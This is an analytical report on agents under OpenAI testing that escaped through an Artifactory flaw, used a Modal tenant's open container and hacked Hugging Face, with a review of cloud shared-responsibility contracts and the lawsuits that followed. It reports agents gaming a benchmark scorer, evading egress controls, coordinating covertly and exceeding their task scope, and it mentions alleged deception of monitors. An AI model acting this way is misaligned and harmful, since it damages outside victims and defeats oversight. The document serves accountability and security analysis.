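# Dividing containment duties among AI labs, compute providers and their customers

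## The July 2026 breach and who controlled what

An AI agent is a model that has tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. Labs, the companies that develop these models, test their agents before release, and some tests measure how well an agent can break into computers. The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment meant to stop code inside it from reaching other systems. If the sandbox fails, the agent can end up on other people's machines. Many of these belong to compute providers, which rent out computers or ready-made environments where customers run their own code. A containment duty is an obligation to keep an agent within its permitted environment, or to detect, stop and report it if it gets out. Cloud contracts divide security work between a provider and its customer, and were not written with an agent escaping from a third company in mind.

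In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and took over an application that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had left open to the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to a lab, the machine to a provider and the application to the provider's customer, while the damage fell on a fourth company. Who had to contain the agents and who should pay depends largely on what each company controlled at the time, and the companies' accounts do not fully agree on that.

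### The path of the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must write a working attack on a known software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its public products. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory was one of the few routes OpenAI allowed for outbound network traffic (egress).

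Artifactory was also the weak point. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software on 8 July and reached the public internet through it. The next day, one agent first tried to connect directly, was blocked by OpenAI's outbound controls, and then got around them through Artifactory. Agents had already used Artifactory to get online in late May, and others had gained administrator rights over it in late June. OpenAI repaired what it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

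The agents next reached Modal, a compute provider. One of Modal's tenants, or customers whose code runs on shared machines, was running an application for CyberGym, an older benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The application did not require a login. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, staff of the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that agents could run their own code in the application by the morning of 9 July. The agents had full control of the tenant's container, the closed-off software environment in which the application ran, and could send requests from it to the internet.

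On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. On 11 July agents uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files when processing them. Later that day they uploaded datasets built to make the servers run the agents' commands. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on a single worker process, the agents had administrative access across several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took complete control of at least one production machine, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

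Hugging Face's summary sounds milder than OpenAI's, mostly because the two tallies measure different things. OpenAI's covers Hugging Face's own systems, while Hugging Face's covers what belonged to its customers. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently linked to the two benchmarks, plus some metadata about search queries. The two companies' agreement on the main events is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, according to Fortune (2026).

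### How many agents, and to what end

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. Some noticed traces of the others in Artifactory and began leaving notes there in folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to post more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a version with more safeguards.

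The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use cannot yield the prize. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents had already worked out how to compute the secret strings that count as proof of success. They had also read the benchmark's paper and inferred that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject a string obtained the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have submitted the strings they had.

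Hugging Face understood the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. Those figures are rough. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the text. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

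Two facts matter more than the details of motive when dividing responsibility. The first is that no person directed the attack. In an ordinary break-in, the burglar is the first party to blame. Here the agents that broke in have no money or legal standing, so the whole loss has to fall on companies that did not intend it. The second is that the instructions did not call for the attack. Each agent's instructions were to use one specified flaw against one specified target, and agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds before they joined in.

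### What each company controlled

OpenAI controlled the most. It trained the models, picked the test, decided how long each agent could run, turned off the filters, built the network boundary and operated the alarms. These choices affected what the agents did as well as where they could go. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym and found the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and supporting software of its public products.

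JFrog wrote Artifactory, the package store that failed, and only JFrog could repair the flaws in its code for every user. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight vulnerabilities that JFrog credited to OpenAI staff in its release notes. But JFrog did not control how OpenAI used the product. OpenAI hosted its own copy, separate from JFrog's cloud service, and gave many test runs the same login to it. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, JFrog did not design Artifactory to stop its users from communicating with one another. OpenAI had made it part of the containment for agents that it was testing for their skill at hacking.

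Modal is a New York company that rents out computing infrastructure for AI work. It controlled the platform and its isolation, which separates each tenant's workload from other tenants and from the platform itself. Modal and OpenAI both say that neither failed, and that the agents took over one customer's container and stayed inside it. Wijk and colleagues wrote the same, though they were not assigned to examine the platform's security. No outside examiner has published a test of the claim. OpenAI's agreement is some evidence for it, because OpenAI would have had some reason to point out a flaw in Modal's platform if it had found one.

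The tenant decided what the application did, whether it required a login, and what else it could reach. If the open access was an oversight, it was a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open in a way its owner did not intend or should not have allowed. The tenant was also in some sense a victim, since the agents used its container as their own for days and found credentials for an email account there. One agent proposed on the message board that it write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections stopped the plan.

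Hugging Face, the main victim, controlled the systems that the agents finally broke into. Its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), went out before anyone had identified the attacker and located the entry point in the company's own data-processing pipeline. In excerpts from its later timeline, which skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company called the individual weaknesses "familiar" and listed unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. It wrote that a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws.

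Another provider involved was a platform where users store software artifacts, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". One of its users had at some point publicly exposed a credential. The agents had it by 9 July and used that person's account until 13 July to store stolen credentials, attack files and saved responses. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond that account. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence, describes agents uploading images to Docker Hub, a store for container images. Docker Hub would fit OpenAI's description of Organization 1, but nobody has confirmed that they are the same.

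Hugging Face and OpenAI each had more than one role. Hugging Face was a victim and also a provider, whose own users had leaked the credentials that got the agents started. In May, during unrelated research, OpenAI's agents had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens and used one to set up a small relay on Spaces, the service on which Hugging Face runs its users' applications. Hugging Face was then in roughly the position Modal would be in that July, hosting a machine that somebody else's agent was using to move traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the May episode led to the July attack. A rule that puts a heavy duty on "providers" and a rule that puts a light one on "victims" would both apply to Hugging Face. OpenAI is also a Hugging Face customer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had touched its data, three days before it found evidence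 that the intruders were its own agents.

### Where the accounts differ

The sharpest disagreement is over the tenant's application. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, gave reporters the company's version in late July. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, he said that a customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", a web address that takes requests without a login, and that anyone on the internet could use it to run code in the customer's sandboxes. He also said the customer's code had a vulnerability, which the agent exploited.

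A missing login and an exploited bug are different failings. If the application was built to run any code people sent it, and the tenant had not required a login, then the agent could use it without breaking in, and the fault lies in the configuration. If the agent needed a bug to gain control, it broke in, and the missing login only let it reach the application. OpenAI described both, writing that the endpoint did not require authentication but that the model still "exploited the application" to gain complete control of the container. This is probably the best account available, because OpenAI conceded an attack despite having a strong incentive to say that its agent had only used an unprotected application.

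OpenAI's description of the breach also changed. On 28 July it said that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reported that one account served as a relay, another stored data, and the agents only looked at the other two. The relay seems to be the container on Modal, and the storage account seems to be the one at Organization 1. But the later technical report mentions no leaked credential in the takeover of the Modal container. Either the July statement grouped an application that had no password with leaked credentials, or it referred to a different relay. The difference matters for the tenant, because losing a password and publishing an application without one are different kinds of carelessness.

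Accounts differ on how much the container mattered. Hugging Face called it the control, staging and egress base for the entire campaign. Wijk and colleagues give it a smaller part, noting that the agents could already reach the internet through Artifactory and that the container was a more convenient way to do so. They also quote OpenAI's explanation that the container helped when the agents could not reach Hugging Face directly from OpenAI's machines and Artifactory allowed only crude requests. Other parts of the campaign ran elsewhere. The agents stored files at Organization 1 and passed commands to the captured Hugging Face workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face based its reconstruction largely on agent logs recovered from the container, which would tend to make the container look central. A login on the tenant's application would probably have slowed the agents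 down, but it is unclear whether it would have stopped them, given how many other routes they found.

Hugging Face also changed its wording. Its first version described a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". In the version Schneier quotes, the agent abused a code-evaluation harness "hosted by a user of" such a provider. The edit shifts attention from Modal to Modal's customer.

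Nobody has said publicly who that customer is. A source in Axios' *Scoop* linked the application to CyberGym, and OpenAI later confirmed the link. Several versions of the benchmark are in circulation, so CyberGym's makers did not necessarily run the application. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym, said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that he did not know who had set up the application, and that whoever did had not done so securely. The customer could be a company, a university group or an individual. How much blame the customer or Modal deserves depends partly on details missing from the published accounts, namely how long the application had been exposed, whether the customer meant it to be public, and whether Modal had warned the customer or had any sign of the traffic passing through.

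### Three duties

Talk of "responsibility" for the breach runs together three obligations that need not fall on the same company.

The duty to prevent escape applies before anything has gone wrong, and it makes most sense to assign it to whoever sets the boundary. OpenAI alone set the first boundary. Neither Modal nor the tenant could have kept the agents inside OpenAI's sandbox, and the tenant presumably didn't know the test was taking place. Both could make their own systems harder to take over, which is a more ordinary security duty that they would have in some form even if AI agents did not exist.

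The second duty is to stop and report an agent that has got out. Who should do this depends on who can see the agent and who can cut it off, and the lab may be badly placed to do either. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July and contacted Modal to have them removed from the tenant's container, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. A provider can switch off a container even if it did nothing to cause the problem. Reporting is a separate task because the company that notices strange traffic may not know whose agent is behind it or whom to call.

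The duty to compensate concerns only money. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists, and somebody has to bear that cost regardless of fault. Law and contract can assign it to the party at fault, to a party that promised to cover it, or to the party that can best afford to insure against it. The party at fault may be unable to pay. If Modal's tenant turns out to be a graduate student who forgot to add a login, Hugging Face would recover very little even if a court held the tenant liable for the whole loss.

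## How cloud providers and customers divide security duties

Compute providers and their customers usually divide security duties under the shared-responsibility model, a standard arrangement that makes each party answerable for its own list of tasks. Modal's response to the July breach followed the model closely. It said that its platform had not been compromised and that the open application belonged to a customer. That response is reasonable within the model's purpose, which is to divide the work of protecting a computer between its owner and the company renting it. The model gives much less guidance when the attacker is another company's agent and the victim is an outsider.

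### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

The best-known division of duties is the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest compute provider. It separates security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the virtualization software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer protects what it puts on top, including its data, its applications and the permissions it grants. A customer that rents a machine is also responsible for the operating system and the firewall settings.

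Some tasks, such as patching, appear on both lists. AWS patches flaws in its infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating system and applications. AWS calls these tasks shared controls, which is a little misleading because AWS and the customer do separate jobs under the same name.

In Microsoft's model, a company that runs its own data center is responsible for every security task. Some tasks pass to Microsoft as the company moves to the cloud, but the company always remains responsible for its data, endpoints, accounts and access management. ("Endpoints" here probably means laptops and phones, so a login on a web address would come under access management.) In Google Cloud's model, the customer starts with its workload and works out which protections it needs, given its regulatory obligations, its own security standards and the requirements of its customers and vendors. Google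 also promises to help customers more closely, which it calls "shared fate".

The shared responsibility model began partly as a way to correct a misunderstanding. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis by Dave Vellante and Krista Case, early customers often believed that AWS would safeguard any data they put in its cloud, and Amazon worked to teach them otherwise. CoreWeave, which rents out machines for AI work, describes the model in *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* as a tool for communicating who is responsible for what. The customer agreement contains the binding promises, which can be narrower than the model's diagram suggests.

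### One login on four kinds of service

The provider's share of security duties depends on the kind of service it rents out. The task that failed in July, making sure that a web address requires a login, illustrates how that share varies.

The customer does all the security work on a rented machine. AWS gives the example of EC2, its virtual machine service, where the customer maintains the operating system, configures the firewall that decides which connections get through, and installs the software that checks passwords. Denvr, a smaller AI cloud, generally handles network security, but its *Shared responsibility model* makes users responsible for open internet ports.

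On a managed platform, the provider also runs the operating system and much of the supporting software. The customer no longer patches the machine but still decides who may use the service. For example, with AWS's storage service S3, AWS runs everything down to the operating system and the customer sets the permissions. Google Cloud's *Statement of shared responsibility for security* describes a similar division for Cloud Build, a service that compiles and packages software. Google secures the service, and the customer is responsible for its configurations and the containers it runs.

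With serverless code, the customer uploads a program, and the provider finds a machine for it and starts it when a request arrives. Much of Modal's business works this way. The provider receives each request before the customer's program does, so it can check for a password first, but the customer still has to decide whether to require one. Vercel, another serverless platform, leaves user access management to the customer.

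With finished software, such as web email, the provider builds the login page and makes it work, and the customer decides who gets an account. This is the only kind of service where the provider takes over most of the work of controlling access. The provider takes over patching the operating system as soon as the customer stops renting bare machines. Access control stays with the customer longer because many web addresses are supposed to be open to everyone, and usually only the customer knows which ones.

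On Modal, the answer also depends on the product. According to *Proxy Tokens*, Modal's page explaining its logins, Web Functions (an older way to put a program at a web address) are public unless the customer adds a setting, while Servers and Endpoints require a token unless the customer turns the requirement off. Modal's *Python SDK Release Notes* date the introduction of Servers and Endpoints to 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the agents arrived in July.

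Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that customers can open Sandboxes, its product for running untrusted code, to traffic without a login, but that this is "never the default". That may well be true of Sandboxes. But Modal describes the application as sitting at a public endpoint and running submitted code in a Sandbox, and it does not name the product behind the endpoint, so it is unclear whether the endpoint was open by default. It was if the tenant used a Web Function, but if the tenant used a Server, somebody had to switch the protection off.

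According to the same note, the application was designed to compile and run code submitted by anyone on the internet. The tenant was therefore in effect offering finished software to the public, which made it the provider for those users. It was responsible for the login both as Modal's customer and as the operator of its own service. The design also makes it more likely that the agents at first used the application roughly as its builder intended.

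### What the standards add

Official standards give the model a common vocabulary and create some pressure to write duties down. In 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined three main types of service, infrastructure, platform and software as a service, based on what the customer controls. A customer of infrastructure controls the operating system and the applications, a customer of a platform controls its applications and perhaps some settings of the environment, and a customer of finished software controls little beyond its own user settings. Besides the provider and the customer, NIST's reference architecture from the same year includes brokers who arrange services, carriers who move the data, and auditors who check the service.

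ISO/IEC 27017, the international code of practice for cloud security, sets out guidance for customers and providers side by side. Its 2015 edition added a control under which the two must assign their shared security roles to identified parties, and document and communicate the assignments. It also has controls on separating tenants and on enabling customers to monitor their use of the service. The code mainly prevents each side from assuming that the other is responsible for a task, though a company can follow it and still assign a task badly.

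The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a more detailed division in its Cloud Controls Matrix, which marks each of around 200 controls as the provider's, the customer's or shared. The alliance also expects providers to apply this division throughout their supply chains, so a provider that rents machines from a larger cloud has to track which duties it has taken over and which it has passed on. This is the closest the general standards come to covering the July case, which involved several companies. But a supply chain consists of companies that buy from one another, and OpenAI's agents were not buying anything from Modal's tenant.

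### The AI versions

AI services have since produced their own versions of the shared responsibility model. Microsoft takes responsibility for the AI infrastructure, model hosting and platform-level safeguards. Its customers are responsible for how they apply the AI, which includes protecting sensitive data and managing prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI model reads. Microsoft's fuller version sorts the tasks into platform, application and usage layers. The customer in this scheme is a company worried about what an AI service might do to it or its data.

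In 2025, AWS published a scoping matrix that sorts agents into four levels of independence. Under "no agency", the system follows fixed steps and people make the changes. "Prescribed agency" lets an agent act once a person approves, "supervised agency" lets it act alone on a task that a person has started, and "full agency" lets it start tasks itself. AWS recommends stronger limits on identity, permissions and monitoring as independence grows. The July agents probably belong under supervised agency, since OpenAI's staff launched the runs and nobody approved the individual steps. An organisation that followed the matrix would have tightened its controls for such agents, but the advice is for whoever deploys the agent, and a stranger whose machine the agent takes over can't use it.

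The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, also from 2025, adds the most new parties. It assigns controls to model providers, application providers and companies that connect models with tools and data, as well as to the cloud provider and the customer. That would help a bank whose chatbot comes from one firm, uses a second firm's model and runs in a third firm's cloud. In July OpenAI filled most of the new roles itself, so the matrix supports the view that containing the agents was OpenAI's job. The matrix does not connect OpenAI to the tenant, which had no part in making, supplying or buying the AI system that attacked it.

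Adding roles can also make the division less clear. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for clouds that run on its chips, divides duties among an operator, a tenant and an end user. The operator secures the layers from the building up to the system that schedules containers, and the tenant configures the software it develops. The end user is responsible for application security and user authentication. This end user is presumably a business that uses the tenant's product and manages its own staff accounts. But if an application has no accounts, the end user is whoever sends a request, which in July was the agent.

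### What the contracts promise

Modal's current security page has a table of duties that fits the July case almost exactly. The customer is responsible for deciding "which endpoints you expose and how they are authenticated", patching its own code, and monitoring its own applications. A customer that runs untrusted code, such as programs its users submit, should use Modal's isolation tools, limit outbound traffic, and keep passwords and other secrets out of those workloads.

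The tenant may never have seen that table. In early June 2026, Modal's page listed the customer's duties as backup, recovery, availability and security measures, and it tied the security measures to the backup and recovery of data. It did not mention endpoints or untrusted code. Modal rewrote the list later, possibly because of the breach. Anyone relying on the current table to blame the tenant would first need to show that it was in force in July. Modal's *Proxy Auth Tokens*, the earlier version of the login page, did warn users that Web Functions were public by default. It did not mention the control that now lets the manager of a customer's account block all addresses that don't require a login.

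Modal promises to run each container in a separate sandbox, isolated from the machine underneath. It also promises to patch critical flaws in its systems within 24 hours of a fix becoming available, and serious ones within a week. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026), in effect since May, adds that the service will work broadly as documented and that Modal will maintain safeguards for the customer's data. If Modal learns of a breach of personal data belonging to the customer, it must notify the customer within 48 hours. Modal owes all of these duties to the customer. Customers on a free trial get the service "as-is", without warranties, so Modal had promised the owner of the CyberGym application very little if it ran on a free account.

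In early June, Modal also promised customers that it would never access their source code or the inputs and outputs of their programs, and that it would read application logs only with permission. Customers have good reasons to want this, but it limits how closely Modal could have inspected what the tenant's application was doing. It may not have prevented Modal from monitoring traffic volumes and destinations, which are distinct from content.

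Modal may suspend a customer's use of the service if it decides this is reasonably necessary to enforce its rights or the customer's obligations. It must first notify the customer and give them a chance to fix the problem, "unless emergency suspension is required". The agreement does not define an emergency, but an attack in progress from a customer's container would surely count.

Modal would still need to base the suspension on its rights or on something the customer had agreed to. That would probably be easy, because customers promise not to let third parties use the service to process malicious code that damages data or programs. They also promise not to give third parties "direct access to or use of the Service". Taken literally, this second promise would cover a public application that runs anybody's code. But Modal's security page gives advice on running code that end users submit,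 so Modal can hardly mean to forbid all such applications.

AWS's standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party. AWS would not need to show that the customer had broken a rule. The agreement also makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, except where AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Under these terms, a customer would be responsible to AWS for a stranger's agent running in the customer's container, even if the customer did not know about the agent.

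Both companies' agreements allow them to suspend a customer but don't require them to. Neither agreement sets a deadline for responding when an outsider reports an attack. A provider that suspends an innocent customer by mistake has to answer to that customer, but these contracts don't make it answerable to anyone for waiting too long. The agreements also cap what either side can recover from the other.

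### The July breach as a list of tasks

OpenAI was also a cloud customer under this model. It reported that on 19 July agents in a separate test run gained control of its managed cloud Kubernetes service, a system for running containers, and created publicly reachable load balancers in its public cloud environment. OpenAI did not name the provider, but whichever provider it used, OpenAI was responsible for securing the containers, the software inside them and the network rules, just as the tenant was responsible for the login on the CyberGym application. OpenAI also had the operator's tasks for Artifactory, which JFrog would have handled if OpenAI had bought the hosted version.

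The table below assigns the main tasks by the model's usual rules. The tenant's tasks follow Modal's current list, part of which may have been written after the breach.

| Task | Owner under the model | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test agents off the internet | OpenAI | Agents got out through Artifactory |
| Fix flaws in Artifactory | JFrog writes the fix, OpenAI installs it | Agents used flaws that neither company knew about |
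| Keep tenants on Modal apart | Modal | Held, according to Modal and OpenAI |
| Require a login on the CyberGym application | Tenant, with a tool from Modal | No login |
| Limit the application's outbound traffic | Tenant, with a tool from Modal | Agents used the container as a relay |
| Keep secrets out of a container exposed to untrusted code | Tenant | Agents found credentials for an email account |
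| Watch for misuse | Tenant for the application, Modal for the platform | Neither has said publicly what it saw |
| Switch off the container | Tenant; Modal may, but need not | Hugging Face asked Modal to remove the agents |
| Protect Hugging Face user credentials | The users | Agents found 14 in a public dataset |
| Secure Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production workers |
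| Warn outsiders about an escaped agent | Nobody | Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself |
| Compensate an outside victim | Nobody | Left to the law |

Some of the tenant's duties are harder than others. Adding a login takes one setting, but limiting outbound traffic requires the tenant to know every address the application legitimately needs. Modal introduced a list of permitted domains for Sandboxes on 9 June, a month before the takeover, and an application written earlier would have needed a code change to use it. The list applies to programs inside a Sandbox, so it would not have restrained the agents if they controlled the container that received the requests rather than a Sandbox that container had started.

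Where it did apply, a strict list of allowed connections could have blocked many of the ones the agents used. OpenAI describes agents using the container to forward requests through short-lived tunnels and return results through public paste sites. The agents also used stolen credentials to enroll the container in Hugging Face's private network, which helped them get around the protections on Hugging Face's code repositories. An application that compiles and tests submitted programs would rarely need any of those connections.

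OpenAI has fewer rows than the tenant, but the number of rows is a poor measure of fault. The shared responsibility model divides work by layer and doesn't measure how dangerous the work is. Blocking internet access for an agent trained to break into computers takes up one row, as does keeping an email password out of a container.

### Strangers and outside victims

The last two rows have no owner because the model divides duties between companies that deal with each other. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI had no agreement with Modal or the tenant about its test. The contracts cover strangers only indirectly, by holding the customer responsible for what it lets them do. This assigns responsibility between the provider and its customer but puts no obligation on the lab whose agent did the damage.

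A victim like Hugging Face is in a worse position than a cloud customer. A commentary published by the Cloud Security Alliance compares Hugging Face to a town downwind of a chemical plant, whose residents never signed a contract with the owner. When a big cloud region fails, by contrast, the customers who suffer have chosen the platform and accepted its terms. Even in the CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to a security product took down about 8.5 million computers, everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product.

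The comparison describes the risk well, but the claim that there was no contract is slightly too strong. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had presumably accepted its terms of use, which may give Hugging Face some legal claim against OpenAI. But if the agents had attacked a company where OpenAI had no account, that company would have had no such contract, and Hugging Face had no known contract with Modal's tenant.

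Hugging Face also cannot easily enforce the contract between Modal and its tenant. California law, which governs Modal's agreement, generally lets an outsider enforce a contract only if benefiting that outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties. Modal and its tenant are very unlikely to have had that purpose for Hugging Face. AWS's agreement expressly rules out most such claims.

But the same principle works against Modal. Hugging Face never agreed that logins were the tenant's responsibility, so Modal's table does not bind Hugging Face. A court could treat the table as evidence of what the industry considers normal, but Modal cannot use it to remove duties that the law may place on Modal towards outsiders.

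SiliconANGLE's analysts want to replace the model with "shared accountability", which would settle who can do what, who can stop an agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. Those are the right questions to ask about the July attack on Hugging Face. But the analysts describe authority spread along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers, and the attack came from outside any such chain. To protect a company in that position, the parties would have to make promises for the benefit of third parties, or the law would have to impose the duties on them. Under the agreements in force in July, Hugging Face could ask Modal to shut down the tenant's container, and Modal could do it, but Hugging Face had no contractual right to insist.

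## The case for holding the lab responsible

So far, California's attorney general and a legal nonprofit have each sued OpenAI over the July breach, and officials in other states have opened inquiries into the company. Neither suit names Modal or its tenant as a defendant. People who would hold the lab responsible argue that it creates the hazard, chooses how much protection to remove, knows the most about the agent, gains the most from the test, and is the only party that can stop an escape where it begins.

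### What sets the lab apart

An application without a login does little harm until somebody attacks it. In July the attackers were agents that OpenAI had trained and assigned hacking tasks. Modal and its tenant did not create that danger, although they may have made it easier for the agents to do damage.

The lab also decides how dangerous the test will be, as OpenAI did when it switched off its filters. During tests by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, the company's own agents broke into outside companies. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the agents did, and that testing without those safeguards is safe only if the containment works. A lab that removes safeguards therefore depends more on containment, and the outsiders who would be harmed if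 containment failed have no say in the decision.

The lab has the earlier test results and the transcripts, so it knows far better than anyone else what the agent might try. It also gets most of the private benefit, because the results help it decide whether and how to release a product, whereas Modal's tenant, for example, got nothing from OpenAI's test.

Preventing escapes at the source protects everyone. A boundary that held at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face, Modal's tenant and the user whose account the agents borrowed for storage. The duty to prevent escape requires a lab to secure only its own systems, which are far fewer than all those on the internet. A lab can fairly object that it can't secure the rest, but that objection is stronger when deciding how much the lab should pay. Anthropic's agents got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and a lab could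 reasonably ask to pay less where a victim's carelessness made the loss worse.

OpenAI can also say that its agents escaped through a flaw that neither it nor JFrog knew about. This is a good defence against a charge of failing to install a patch, but a weaker defence of the design. When the agents being tested are good at finding flaws, an undiscovered flaw in software that connects them to the internet is one of the likelier ways for containment to fail. Agents had also got online through Artifactory weeks before the July tests.

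### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders that let a plaintiff add parties later. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

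One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Much of it concerns OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes an allegation that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

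The state could win a deception claim without a court deciding who must contain an escaped agent. A company that advertises secure sandboxes and runs insecure ones may have misled its customers even if no agent gets out. This makes the claim easier to prove but less useful as a precedent, since another lab could avoid such a claim by promising less.

The public nuisance claim comes closer to a containment duty. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the provisions Bonta cites cover interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. But the July attack mostly damaged one private company, so Bonta relies heavily on the harm future attacks might cause. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) lists power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions among the state's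 concerns.

That argument is stronger if OpenAI's agents escape often. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports his allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the full set of incidents. Without those details, the total is hard to interpret, because "lost control" could describe anything from an attack on a foreign government's health database, which Bonta also alleges, to an agent exceeding its permissions inside OpenAI's own network.

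The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were a single violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted every customer who received a misleading safety claim, the total could be enormous. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty. None of these remedies is meant to reimburse Hugging Face.

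In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Businesses already pay to protect themselves from human criminals, though, and many of the same precautions work against agents, so his principle is most persuasive for the costs that escaped agents add.

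OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other labs do share the problem, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed break-ins by their own models, but that doesn't establish whether OpenAI took enough care. The company's formal defence may rest on other grounds. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and Bonta's claims were still allegations.

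### Other states and the September lawsuit

Republican attorneys general from 15 states put OpenAI on notice in early August. They told Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to keep evidence of the Hugging Face breach, according to Mack (2026) in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The evidence included notes that an agent had left itself on escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

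Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also describes a letter that Alabama and other states sent earlier that month, demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama does not appear to have announced any findings.

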